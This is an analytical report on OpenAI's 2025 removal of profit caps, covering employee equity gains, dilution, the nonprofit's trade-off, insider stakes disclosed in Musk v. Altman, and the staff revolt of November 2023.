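The lower cap removes almost three-fifths of the expected value, all of it from an outcome that the holder will probably never see. If the chance of 50-fold growth were only 1%, the same cap would reduce the expected value much less, from 2.48 times to 2.08.

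The nonprofit had something like a call option on every capped holding, a right to any value above a set level. Such an option becomes more valuable as the holding's value approaches that level. If OpenAI had dropped its caps in early 2023, when it was worth about $29 billion, holders of new units would have benefited only if the company's value later rose a great deal. By October 2025 the valuation had risen about 17-fold, and some holders were probably at or near the lower of the two reported caps.

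### A $2 million grant from early 2023

Multiplying an old grant's original value by the growth in OpenAI's valuation overstates what the grant is worth today, because existing holdings are diluted to a smaller fraction of the company whenever it issues stock to new investors or employees. The calculation here assumes 40% dilution between early 2023 and August 2026, so a holder who began with 0.010% of the company ended with 0.006%.

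Share prices give a rough check on that assumption. SoftBank paid $210 a unit in December 2024, at a $157 billion valuation. *OpenAI Pre-IPO Shares*, an investor's guide by Nichols, puts the price in the $852 billion round of early 2026 at about $694 a share. The valuation rose 5.4-fold but the price only 3.3-fold, which implies dilution of about 39% if each unit became one share. An August price in *How to invest in OpenAI pre-IPO*, by the private-share marketplace Forge, implies nearly the same number of shares as Nichols's figure.

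The funding rounds provide another check. New investors put in $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, about $41 billion at $300 billion, and $122 billion at $852 billion. Together, those rounds would have reduced an existing holder's percentage stake to about 71% of its original size. New stock for employees and the Foundation's larger stake could easily account for the rest of the dilution.

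On that basis, the holding grew as follows:

- $852 billion is 29.4 times $29 billion;
- after 40% dilution, the holding was worth 17.6 times its original value;
- a $2 million grant was therefore worth about $35.3 million.

Forge gives $28 billion instead of $29 billion for the 2023 valuation, which would add about $1 million to the result. The dilution assumption matters more:

| Dilution since the grant | No cap | Cap of 100 times | Cap of 10 times |
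|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $44.1 million | $44.1 million | $20 million at most |
| 40% | $35.3 million | $35.3 million | $20 million at most |
| 55% | $26.4 million | $26.4 million | $20 million at most |

A 10-times cap would matter unless dilution exceeded 66%. At 40% dilution, removing the cap added at least $15.3 million. The true figure is somewhat higher because the capped grant was worth less than $20 million in 2026. That was the most the holder could ever have received, and it would have come over many years from profits OpenAI had yet to earn. These figures are before tax and cover the whole grant, about seven-eighths of which would have vested by August 2026 on the standard schedule.

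A 100-times cap would have been $200 million. It would not have limited the holder at August's price, but it would still have lowered the value of her units slightly, because OpenAI might one day be worth several trillion dollars, enough for the cap to apply.

The reported 20% annual increase in the cap may not have applied to staff, but if it did, removing the cap could have been worth far less than $15 million to this holder. If the increase compounded, her cap would have risen from 10 times to 12 after one year and 14.4 after two, and would have passed her August 2026 multiple of 17.6 early in the fourth. OpenAI does not expect positive cash flow until 2030, according to projections cited in *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), a report from the data firm PitchBook, so the cap could have risen well above that multiple before there were any profits to distribute.

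### Grants from other years

The value of removing a cap depends heavily on when OpenAI made the employee's grant. With 40% dilution, the company's valuation has to rise 16.7-fold for a holding to reach 10 times its original value, and 167-fold for it to reach 100 times.

| Date of grant | Valuation at the grant | Valuation at which a 10-times cap starts to bind | Valuation at which a 100-times cap starts to bind |
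|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.94 billion | $32 billion | $323 billion |
| Early 2023 | $29 billion | $483 billion | $4.8 trillion |
| Early 2024 | $86 billion | $1.4 trillion | $14 trillion |
| October 2024 | $157 billion | $2.6 trillion | $26 trillion |
| March 2025 | $300 billion | $5 trillion | $50 trillion |

The 2019 valuation, from Forge, is less certain than the later ones, and people who have held units since then have probably been diluted by much more than 40%. But even if they kept only a quarter of their original share of the company, their units would have grown about 110-fold by August 2026. The Vietnamese site index.vn is a weak source, but its report that the holdings of employees who joined seven years ago have grown more than 100-fold is consistent with this estimate. The earliest staff may therefore have passed even the more generous cap.

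For someone who joined in 2025, the 10-times cap would have mattered only if OpenAI became about as valuable as the largest listed companies in the world. The exchange also reduced every other holder's share, because the nonprofit's new stock had to come from them. Not For Private Gain cites a 2023 Reuters report that the nonprofit had about 2% of the equity, plus its right to profits above the caps. If that is correct, and everyone else gave up the same proportion, their combined share fell from 98% to 74%, and each holder's stake shrank by about a quarter. That was a good trade for a holder who had reached her cap, but it may have been a poor one for a recent hire unless the conversion also made OpenAI more valuable.

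### Growth, funding and the cap

Taylor wrote in September 2025 that the recapitalization would let OpenAI raise the capital its mission required. Investors in the two funding rounds before May 2025 could reportedly demand back $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI did not free itself from nonprofit control by certain deadlines. The nonprofit kept control, so the investors must have accepted different terms, and uncapped stock was probably a large part of what they got in return.

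In October 2025, a new agreement with Microsoft lifted a restriction on OpenAI's fundraising that had been in place since 2019, Fortune reported. Four months later, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), $35 billion of Amazon's investment depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. Going public would have been much harder with several kinds of capped claim in separate holding companies.

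New funding does not by itself make employees richer. Of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March 2026, $122 billion was money that investors had just paid the company for stock. Employees gain only if OpenAI uses the money to build a more valuable business, or if it would have failed without the money. The second possibility is serious, since Rolfes cites projections that the company will burn $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. If the caps had really stopped OpenAI from raising such sums, they would have cost staff much more than the profits above the caps.

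It is less clear that OpenAI had to lift the caps on existing holdings. The blogger thezvi accepts in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that new investors might insist on uncapped stock, but sees no reason to give earlier investors the same terms for nothing. He also doubts that investors who bought in at a valuation below $200 billion would have asked for refunds from a company worth $500 billion. His point about refunds is good, but the $500 billion valuation probably assumed that the conversion would succeed, and a failure could have lowered it considerably.

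In *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, Levine (May 2025) offers some support for thezvi's main argument. He wrote that every investor's claim had been capped "until recently", which suggests that OpenAI had already sold some uncapped claims while leaving the older caps in place. If so, the company could have kept the caps on employees' old units and given uncapped stock only to new investors and in new grants. But the structure would have been untidy, with colleagues holding claims on different terms, and a stock market listing might have been more difficult.

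The three sources of gain (growth, funding and the removal of the cap) are hard to separate even in a single example. On the assumptions above, the early-2023 grant was worth about $24.1 million at the time of the conversion, when dilution had reached about 30%. Lifting a 10-times cap then added at least $4.1 million. A further $11.2 million came from later growth, as OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion to $852 billion. The holder could benefit from that growth only because the cap was gone, and the growth itself may have depended on money that investors would not have provided under the old structure. We can say with some confidence only that a 10-times cap would have allowed $18 million of her $33.3 million total gain and ruled out the remaining $15.3 million.

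### Prices before the conversion

Staff may have received part of the value of the cap's removal well before October 2025, by selling units in tender offers. Buyers who expected OpenAI to exchange the units for ordinary stock had reason to pay close to the price of ordinary stock.

Suppose a unit originally worth $1 would be worth $12 without a cap and $8 with one. A buyer who thinks the cap has a 90% chance of disappearing should pay up to 0.9 × $12 + 0.1 × $8 = $11.60. When the company then removes the cap, the price rises by 40 cents, so the change on that day reflects only a tenth of the $4 that the removal is worth.

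Actual prices fit this pattern. The employee sale that Ghaffary reported on 2 October 2025 used the same $500 billion valuation as the recapitalization 26 days later. At that price, buyers paid about 12 times the original value of early-2023 units, on the dilution assumption used here. Nobody would knowingly pay that much for a claim capped at 10 times its original value, so either those units had a higher cap or the buyers were confident that the cap would soon be gone.

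The buyers had good reason to be confident. OpenAI had announced in May that everyone would have stock, and by September it had a preliminary agreement with Microsoft. The December 2024 sale is harder to interpret, because news of it came about ten days before OpenAI published its first plan. But SoftBank was already an investor, and the price matched a funding round whose terms reportedly anticipated a change of structure.

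Staff who sold units in early October therefore probably received most of the value that removing the cap added to those units, while buyers took on the small remaining risk that the conversion would fail. Staff who sold in 2023 received much less of that value, if any.

### The nonprofit's claim to the excess

Profits above a cap belonged to the nonprofit, so if OpenAI earned the profits that its valuation implied, the nonprofit would eventually have received the $15.3 million that a 10-times cap kept from the early-2023 employee. Not For Private Gain (2025) warned in a May letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, that dropping the caps would transfer "potentially extraordinary future wealth and power from the public to OpenAI's investors". Employees also benefited from this change.

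Thezvi calls the exchange theft. He puts the nonprofit's loss above $250 billion and thinks one could plausibly argue for more than $500 billion, but leaves the full calculation to others. He starts from Levine's estimate that all the capped claims together went up to about $272 billion. Fortune reported similar caps in 2023, totaling $242 billion for Microsoft and the venture investors. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion in profits, the nonprofit would have received $728 billion under Levine's estimate, compared with $260 billion from a 26% stake.

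If total profits are about $368 billion, the nonprofit gets roughly $96 billion either way. With smaller profits, it is better off owning stock. If OpenAI paid out only $100 billion, a 26% stake would bring the nonprofit $26 billion, whereas the old arrangement might have given it about $2 billion. But even a fairly small chance of a huge success can make the old arrangement worth more. If there is a 90% chance that OpenAI pays out $100 billion and a 10% chance that it pays out $1 trillion, the old arrangement has an expected value of about $75 billion and the new stock about $49 billion. The stock is the better deal in this example only if the chance of the $1 trillion payout is below about 5%. Investors who value the company at $500 billion must think the chance is much higher than that.

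Several things make the loss smaller than this suggests. Investors with uncapped claims would have shared in the profits above everyone else's caps. Thezvi himself thinks Levine's estimate was too low at the time and needs an adjustment for equity that OpenAI has sold since. Most importantly, if the caps had risen 20% a year, a total of $272 billion would have grown to about $677 billion after five years, and the break-even point would have moved to about $915 billion. The nonprofit very probably gave up more than it received if the caps were fixed, but if they rose at that rate, whether it did depends on how soon OpenAI would have started to pay out profits. Raising the caps would itself have been an earlier transfer away from the nonprofit.

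OpenAI's defence is largely about how soon the nonprofit gets resources and how much it gets. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the board's chair wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old structure, it would have had to wait until OpenAI made large profits and the capped holders had received their shares. It now owned stock worth about $130 billion, which would gain value as the company grew, and had committed $25 billion to work on health and on protecting society from AI's risks. By February 2026 the company put the stake at more than $180 billion. Taylor also stressed that the nonprofit remained in control.

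The stake benefits the nonprofit because a charity can plan around a large holding in a valuable company more easily than around profits that may never come. But the stake could still be worth less than what the nonprofit gave up for it, so its size does not show that the nonprofit received a fair price. OpenAI's argument about fundraising does not show this either. It is a reason to offer uncapped stock to future investors, but not to give the profits above the cap to people who already held capped units.

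The warrant was supposed to give the Foundation extra stock if OpenAI became extremely successful, but it takes effect only at a very high valuation. The early-2023 grant was already worth about 12 times its original value at the conversion, and it would be worth about 120 times that original value, or $241 million, before the Foundation received any extra stock. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit would have begun to collect when the grant reached $20 million or $200 million, depending on the cap. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for rapid growth when caution might serve the public better.

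### No public valuation of the exchange

OpenAI has disclosed the value of the Foundation's new stock but not the value of its old claim. OpenAI says that independent financial advisers advised the Foundation's board, which approved the terms unanimously. It has not published the advisers' valuation, the profit caps or the number of shares the Foundation could receive under the warrant. Not For Private Gain concluded that the nonprofit's stake cannot be fully assessed without these details. The group thinks it unlikely that the stock and warrant together match the old claim's expected value under OpenAI's own financial projections.

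The regulators' documents do not provide the missing information. In a memorandum of 27 October 2025, the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object to the recapitalization, relying on OpenAI's representation that it was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. In it, he stated that he was "expressly and solely" relying on what OpenAI had provided. The memorandum gives no figure for what the nonprofit gave up or what it received. His office may have seen a valuation during its review, but no valuation is public.

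A stock market listing will force OpenAI to publish far more about its finances, but Rolfes expects the prospectus to omit the size of the warrant. In that case, employees will know the price of their shares but not how many more shares the Foundation could receive, and the public will still be unable to calculate what the nonprofit gave up.

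## Who gained most, and did they help to decide the conversion?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, has the largest disclosed stake of any current or former employee. In May 2026 he put it at almost $30 billion, which was perhaps a quarter of the OpenAI equity that current and former staff then held. He had no seat on the board that approved the conversion. Altman had a seat, but he says he owns no OpenAI stock directly. The other seven directors' holdings, if any, do not appear to be public.

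### How much of the company belongs to staff

OpenAI gives only a combined figure of 47% for employees and investors. The best indication of the split is a report by The Information, which Reuters summarised but could not verify in *OpenAI earmarks $50 billion for employee stock grant pool, The Information reports* (2026). According to the report, OpenAI had given out $80 billion of vested equity, and in the autumn of 2025 it set aside another 10% of the company for future grants. At the company's $500 billion valuation then, $80 billion was 16%, which would leave 31% for investors other than Microsoft.

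Staff may have owned somewhat less than 16%. If the $80 billion includes everything OpenAI ever granted, it includes units that staff had already sold to investors. The units they sold between late 2024 and October 2025 were worth at most about $13 billion at October's price. Excluding those units, staff would have held about 13%. Investors may have held as little as 21%, if the 47% already included the pool for future grants.

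Later funding made the staff's share of the company smaller but much more valuable. The $122 billion round of March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, gave new investors about a seventh of the company and reduced everyone else's percentage by the same proportion. The other six-sevenths was worth $730 billion, 46% more than the whole company had been worth five months earlier. The table applies these changes to the stakes of the staff and the Foundation, and works backwards from the stakes that Brockman and his fellow co-founder Ilya Sutskever disclosed in 2026.

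| Holder | Share in October 2025 | Value at $500 billion | Share after March 2026 | Value at $852 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and former staff (vested) | 16% | $80 billion | 13.7% | $117 billion |
| Brockman | 4.1% | $21 billion | 3.5% | $30 billion |
| Sutskever | 1.0% | $5 billion | 0.8% | $7 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | 22.3% | $190 billion |

These estimates leave out new grants and later sales. The method is probably not far wrong, because its result for the Foundation is close to the figure of about $200 billion that Quartz reported OpenAI gave in May 2026. If the $80 billion includes the founders' holdings, two people owned nearly a third of it.

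### Staff who joined before and after ChatGPT

Recent recruits have also done extremely well by ordinary standards. OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across a workforce of roughly 4,000, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Fortune (2026) cites, which are based on data from the pay-research firm Equilar. *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation*, a post by the American employee-ownership organisation NCEO, puts the average at about 4.5 times what Google disclosed before its 2004 listing, after adjusting for inflation. Without that adjustment, it was 34 times the average of 18 other large technology companies in the year each went public.

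That average covers one year's stock pay and leaves out the growth of older grants, which accounts for most of the difference between early and late arrivals. With no cap, the $2 million grant from early 2023 would have grown to about $35 million by August 2026. A $2 million grant made in December 2024 had grown to about $6.6 million by early 2026, judging by the 3.3-fold rise in the share price. Someone hired in December 2024 would have needed a grant of nearly $11 million to match the colleague from early 2023. A few sought-after researchers may have received that much, but with average stock pay of $1.5 million a year, most people probably did not.

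Employees who joined before ChatGPT's release probably did better still, since they received their units when outsiders had less reason to think OpenAI would make money. They were few, since only about 400 current and former staff had grants old enough for the December 2024 sale, a tenth of OpenAI's workforce a year later. OpenAI has not published holdings by starting date, so the exact gap is unknown.

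### Brockman's $30 billion

Brockman disclosed his stake as a witness in Musk v. Altman, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk had donated about $38 million to OpenAI in its early years. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly by turning the nonprofit into a for-profit business. He wanted both men removed, the conversion undone and $150 billion in damages, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). Shortly before the trial, he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity. OpenAI argued that Musk, who owns the competitor xAI, was suing to hurt a rival.

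On the stand, Brockman first acknowledged that his stake was worth more than $20 billion, then agreed that it was closer to $30 billion. He had invested none of his own money, Newsday reported. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, then turned to a private journal from 2017, in which Brockman had written, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman said the founders already knew they needed a for-profit, and that he was choosing between accepting Musk's terms and building one without him. "If I can reach a billion dollars, I feel I'm good," he said of his thinking. Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion* gives the fullest account of the exchange.

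Molo asked why, in that case, he had not given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. Brockman replied that the team had built OpenAI through "blood, sweat and tears" since Musk left. Molo repeated the question several times, and when OpenAI's lawyers objected, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that Brockman "hasn't really answered the question". Brockman could hardly have sold $29 billion of stock, because the latest sale was limited to $30 million per person. But he could have pledged it, or asked OpenAI to approve a gift of the shares.

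Brockman's broader answer was that "compensation was certainly secondary to the mission" (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake*, 2026). He said that when he received the stake in 2018, nothing suggested OpenAI would ever succeed financially.

The journal entry shows that Brockman was thinking about money when he helped to decide OpenAI's future, but it is weaker evidence that money decided the matter. Both options he was weighing involved a for-profit company, so his hope of a billion dollars does not explain why he wanted one at all. He also wrote the entry eight years before the conversion.

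How much he gained from the conversion itself depends on his profit cap, which is not public. If his units grew about 110-fold, as the earliest units may have done, they were originally worth around $270 million. A cap of 10 times would then have limited him to $2.7 billion, so removing it was worth at least $27 billion to him. A cap of 100 times would have limited him to $27 billion, and removing it was worth at least $3 billion. The original value is plausible because it would have been about 14% of the company's $1.94 billion value in 2019, and he and Sutskever had proposed 11% each in the 2017 talks. On these assumptions, even the lower cap would have allowed him nearly three times the sum in his journal.

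Brockman also had financial ties to Altman. In 2017 Altman gave him a stake, then worth $10 million, in the family office that manages Altman's private wealth. Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, warned Musk in an email that Brockman might have "greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. When asked whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman said he did not know that he "would say it quite like that". Brockman owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras while OpenAI was discussing whether to buy the company, and OpenAI has since agreed to spend heavily on its chips. He also has a stake in Helion Energy, a fusion company in which Altman has invested hundreds of millions of dollars.

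### Sutskever and Altman

Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist until he left in 2024, testified a week after Brockman that his stake was worth roughly $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). That is less than a quarter of Brockman's, although the two had proposed equal shares for themselves in 2017. The reason for the difference is not public. Sutskever may have received less, sold more or lost unvested units when he left. He had no position at OpenAI by the time it published its first conversion plan, but he gained from the conversion like any other holder.

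Altman testified that he has no direct stake in OpenAI but confirmed an indirect one through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, Bloomberg Government reported. Having no direct stake is unusual for the head of such a valuable company. The size of his indirect stake is not public. Molo accused him of misleading the Senate in 2023, when he said he had no equity in OpenAI and did not mention the indirect stake.

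In September 2024, while OpenAI was considering a change of structure, Altman and Friar told staff that investors were concerned about Altman's lack of equity, according to Fortune (2024). Taylor, the board's chair, said the directors had discussed whether giving Altman stock would help the company and its mission, but had not decided anything. Altman still had no direct stake when he testified in May 2026, seven months after the conversion, and no later grant is publicly known.

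Altman can gain from OpenAI's growth whether or not he holds its stock, because he has invested in several companies that do business with it and benefits if OpenAI buys more from them. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expects the planned stock market listing to bring closer scrutiny of those deals. Altman told the court that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and stayed out of decisions where appropriate. These investments would have given him a reason to want OpenAI to raise and spend more money, but no particular reason to care about the caps on other people's units.

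### Who approved the conversion

The nonprofit's board, which approved the terms, had eight directors, according to OpenAI:

- Bret Taylor, the chair;
- Adam D'Angelo;
- Sue Desmond-Hellmann;
- Zico Kolter;
- Paul Nakasone;
- Adebayo Ogunlesi;
- Nicole Seligman;
- Sam Altman, the only one OpenAI does not call independent.

Most of the directors probably owned no part of the company. OpenAI's 2019 rules limited directors with a stake to a minority of the board and barred them from voting on conflicts of interest, such as lifting the profit cap. It is unclear whether those rules still applied in 2025, or whether Altman voted. OpenAI's stock market listing should partly clarify who owned shares, because US rules require a company to disclose the shareholdings of its directors and top executives. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that the company filed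 its first papers confidentially, so those figures are not yet available.

The directors also had a conflict unrelated to their own money. They had to get the best terms for the nonprofit, but all except Kolter would also sit on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, which had an interest in attracting capital. A second director was due to give up that dual role within a year of the recapitalization. Altman runs both the nonprofit and OpenAI Group. Molo asked him whether, as head of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI Group's chief executive, he would fire himself. "I have no present intent of doing so," Altman eventually answered, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

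### Did self-interest shape the decision?

From what is known, insiders did not vote to lift their own caps. Brockman had no vote, and Altman had no capped units of his own. If the independent directors held no stock, the people who approved the exchange gained little or nothing from it directly.

But people can influence a decision without voting on it. Directors usually depend on executives for information and for the proposals they consider. Altman testified that he agreed to return after his dismissal in November 2023 only if the old board left and was replaced by one that "would work with me". D'Angelo, who had been on the board that dismissed him, stayed, but the others who approved the conversion joined later. This doesn't show that the directors did what Altman wanted, but calling them "independent" overstates their distance from him. Staff mattered too, since OpenAI gives the need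 to "attract and retain the talent" as one of its reasons for the recapitalization, which made pleasing people who held units part of the purpose.

Two outside checks make it harder to argue that insiders pushed the deal through unexamined. The board had independent financial advisers, and OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had no money at stake. These checks are less useful for judging the price, for which there is still no public valuation.

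David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that the nonprofit gave up significant value in 2025, as it had in a 2023 deal with Microsoft, without adequately evaluating what it got in return. A lawyer for Microsoft asked him whether there was any part of its mission that a nonprofit with $200 billion could not afford. Schizer replied that it could have had more money if the board had done its duty, Piedmont Exedra reported. His reply was sound, since a large sum can still be too little. But Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, his opinion assumed they would prove the facts they had given him, and he had not valued the exchange himself.

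Brockman points to the risk he took in 2018, when OpenAI was running out of money and ChatGPT was more than four years away. That risk explains well why he has a large stake, but it does little to justify removing the cap. The first investors' high cap already reflected the risk, and the founders' cap presumably did too. Most of the risk had passed by October 2025, when the conversion removed the limit that holders had accepted on their returns.

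Insiders gained most from OpenAI's decision to lift the caps on units that staff already held. The need for new capital does not fully explain that decision. The public evidence shows that insiders had a motive and some influence, but it does not show that the board would have decided differently without them.

### The verdict

The jury in Musk v. Altman did not reach these questions because it found that Musk had sued too late. Its nine members returned that finding on 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

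Each kind of claim has a legal deadline, so OpenAI only had to show that any harm to Musk had occurred before a certain date. The American Bazaar reported that the dates for the three claims were 5 August 2021, 14 November 2021 and 5 August 2022. All three are more than two years before OpenAI published its first conversion plan. The verdict therefore concerned the company's earlier turn to profit, and the jurors did not decide whether the exchange of October 2025 was fair. The Decoder (2026) noted from the verdict form that they answered only the questions about timing and did not rule on the allegations.

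Musk called this a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor, thought his chances were poor because a deadline is "usually a clear rule", according to Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. If Musk won the appeal, the case would probably go to a new trial, since no jury has yet considered whether his accusations are true.

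## Did money drive the staff revolt of November 2023?

Money was probably one reason almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign in November 2023, but the evidence does not show that it was the main one. The company's chief operating officer put the staff's equity at about $25 billion, and for a few days OpenAI looked close to collapse. Staff also had other reasons to join the threat, including loyalty to Altman, anger at a board that would not explain itself, and pressure from colleagues. Money's clearest effect was on the threat's credibility. People believed staff might leave largely because Microsoft could afford to replace what they would lose.

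### Five days in November

At noon on Friday 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four directors made the decision: Sutskever, D'Angelo, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. Microsoft was told 10 to 15 minutes before Altman was, according to GeekWire's account of documents from Musk's lawsuit.

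Over the weekend, executives and investors tried to get Altman reinstated. On Sunday the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. That night, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) announced that Altman and Brockman would be joining Microsoft.

The staff letter followed on Monday. According to The Guardian, its signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman's new Microsoft subsidiary, and would do so "imminently" unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. By the end of the day 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023). Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of Taylor, the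 economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat.

### What staff stood to lose

Altman's dismissal came just before staff were due to sell units to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion. The Information reported that weekend that the sale was in its final stages and could have closed in December. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to happen, or thought the price would fall. That night the sale "appeared safe", apparently because Altman's return looked likely. The board then chose Shear instead. On Monday, Fortune (2023) reported that the investors had not yet wired the money and that the sale was almost certain not to happen without Altman.

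The share sale resumed after Altman returned. The Information put its size at up to $1 billion, possibly more, and Newsio (2023), carrying a CNBC report, confirmed at the end of November that the price had not changed. Anyone hoping to sell therefore had an obvious reason to want Altman reinstated.

But the sale was a small part of what staff had at stake. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote in text messages to Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would take $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested units. The Information found the messages among the court documents, and Siegler quotes its report in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*. A $1 billion sale was 4% of the lower figure. Spread evenly over 770 employees, $25 billion is about $32 million each, though early staff held far more than new staff.

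Siegler connects the total to OpenAI's $29 billion valuation from earlier that year. That seems unlikely, because staff would then have owned practically the whole company, leaving nothing for Microsoft and the other investors. At the $86 billion price of the pending sale, $29 billion is about a third of OpenAI, which is much more plausible. If Lightcap used that price, Microsoft was considering paying staff about as much per unit as Thrive was.

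Nearly half of the signatories probably had nothing to sell in December. Only about 400 current and former staff had grants from before December 2022, so at least 370 of the 770 employees had received their first units since then. On the standard schedule, none of those units had vested. Only 23 employees did not sign, so at least 347 of these newcomers, or about 94%, must have signed. The chance to sell at $86 billion cannot have been their reason. But they did have unvested units, which would become worthless if OpenAI collapsed, and a grant from early 2023 had nearly tripled in value on paper.

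### Microsoft's offer to match

Staff who resigned would normally have lost their unvested units, but Microsoft was prepared to make up the loss. On the Saturday after the dismissal, its lawyers drew up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to take in Altman and anyone who followed him. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing the team would cost roughly $25 billion, which GeekWire describes as enough to match pay and unvested equity.

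When OpenAI's staff signed Monday's letter threatening to resign, Microsoft had not yet promised to match their compensation. The letter mentioned only an assurance from Microsoft that there were jobs for everyone. On Tuesday, by which time 747 people had signed, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly told OpenAI's employees that they had a role at Microsoft that "matches your compensation", according to The Hill's *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign*.

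Employees may well have guessed that they would be compensated if they left. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, a commentary written during the crisis, called their units "now worthless" and predicted that Microsoft would replace them with its own stock, in packages of more than $10 million for key people who had been at OpenAI for several years. On Monday Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match the full cash and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, according to Fortune (2023). Other staff had reason to hope for a similar offer.

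If staff had cared only about money, Scott's promise should have made them less concerned about whether Altman came back, since their holdings would have been safe either way. Altman returned that same night, so we can't check whether it did.

### Other reasons to sign

Each explanation leads to different expectations about who would sign and when, but outsiders can check only some of them.

| Main motive | What one would expect | Can outsiders check it? |
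|---|---|---|
| Money | The largest holders sign first, and newcomers sign less often | Partly, because no public list matches signatures to holdings |
| Loyalty to Altman | Support begins at once, before other employers make offers | Yes |
| Anger at the board's silence | People who know the board's reasons do not sign | For two people |
| Fear for the work | Views on the mission matter more than holdings | Only in small groups |
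| Pressure from colleagues | Signatures come in a rush, and people who hold out describe pressure | Partly |

There is good evidence that loyalty helped drive the revolt. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, and several other researchers resigned on the Friday night, two days before Microsoft announced that it would hire anyone. They presumably gave up unvested units. In an email that weekend, Scott described a "whole horde" of employees who had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. Altman had cultivated this loyalty. He has said that he personally approved every hire, and he gave early employees some of his own equity, so their loyalty is hard to separate from money. He and Brockman also seem to have sought support during the crisis. McCauley said in her deposition that the board heard reports of the two men phoning employees to tell them "There's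 been an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra.

The board made the revolt easier by explaining almost nothing. Newsio's *Majority of OpenAI employees threaten to quit and join Microsoft* (2023) quotes the signatories' complaint that, despite many requests, the directors had "never provided any evidence" for their allegations. At one meeting, Murati and other executives told the directors to explain themselves or resign within 30 minutes, or the executives would quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Nadella testified in 2026 that he could not get clear answers either, and Courthouse News quotes him calling it "amateur city." He held no units, though Microsoft had billions at stake.

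Toner's later testimony suggests why the directors found their decision hard to explain. Fortune (2026) reported that she told the court there was "no one single cause" but a pattern relating to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. A list of incidents might have persuaded some staff, but it might also have exposed the executives who had supplied it.

The board's silence about why it fired Altman cannot explain why Murati and Sutskever signed the letter, because both knew the reasons well. Murati, who was briefly interim chief executive, had told directors of her doubts about Altman and helped to document his conduct. Sutskever had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

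Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He also had about $4 billion in vested units at stake, by Lightcap's figures. He had the same units on Friday, when he voted to dismiss Altman, so they did not stop him from starting the crisis. But he may not have foreseen how much the vote would endanger them, so money could still have influenced his change of mind.

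There is a little evidence that views about AI affected who signed. An informal online count, made when about 700 employees had signed, found signatures from only five of the nine people who had written one OpenAI interpretability paper (a study of how AI models work internally) and still worked there. At the company-wide rate, eight would have signed. These researchers held the same kind of units as everyone else, so money does not obviously explain the difference. But the group is very small, somebody chose it after seeing the names, and some of the other four may have signed later that day.

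### How the signatures spread

Monday's reports show how fast the letter spread. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500 signatures, and The Decoder's *OpenAI crumbles in just three days* (2023) reported about 650, then 730. One would expect a rush like this whether people felt pressed to join in or several hundred angry people woke up to the same letter.

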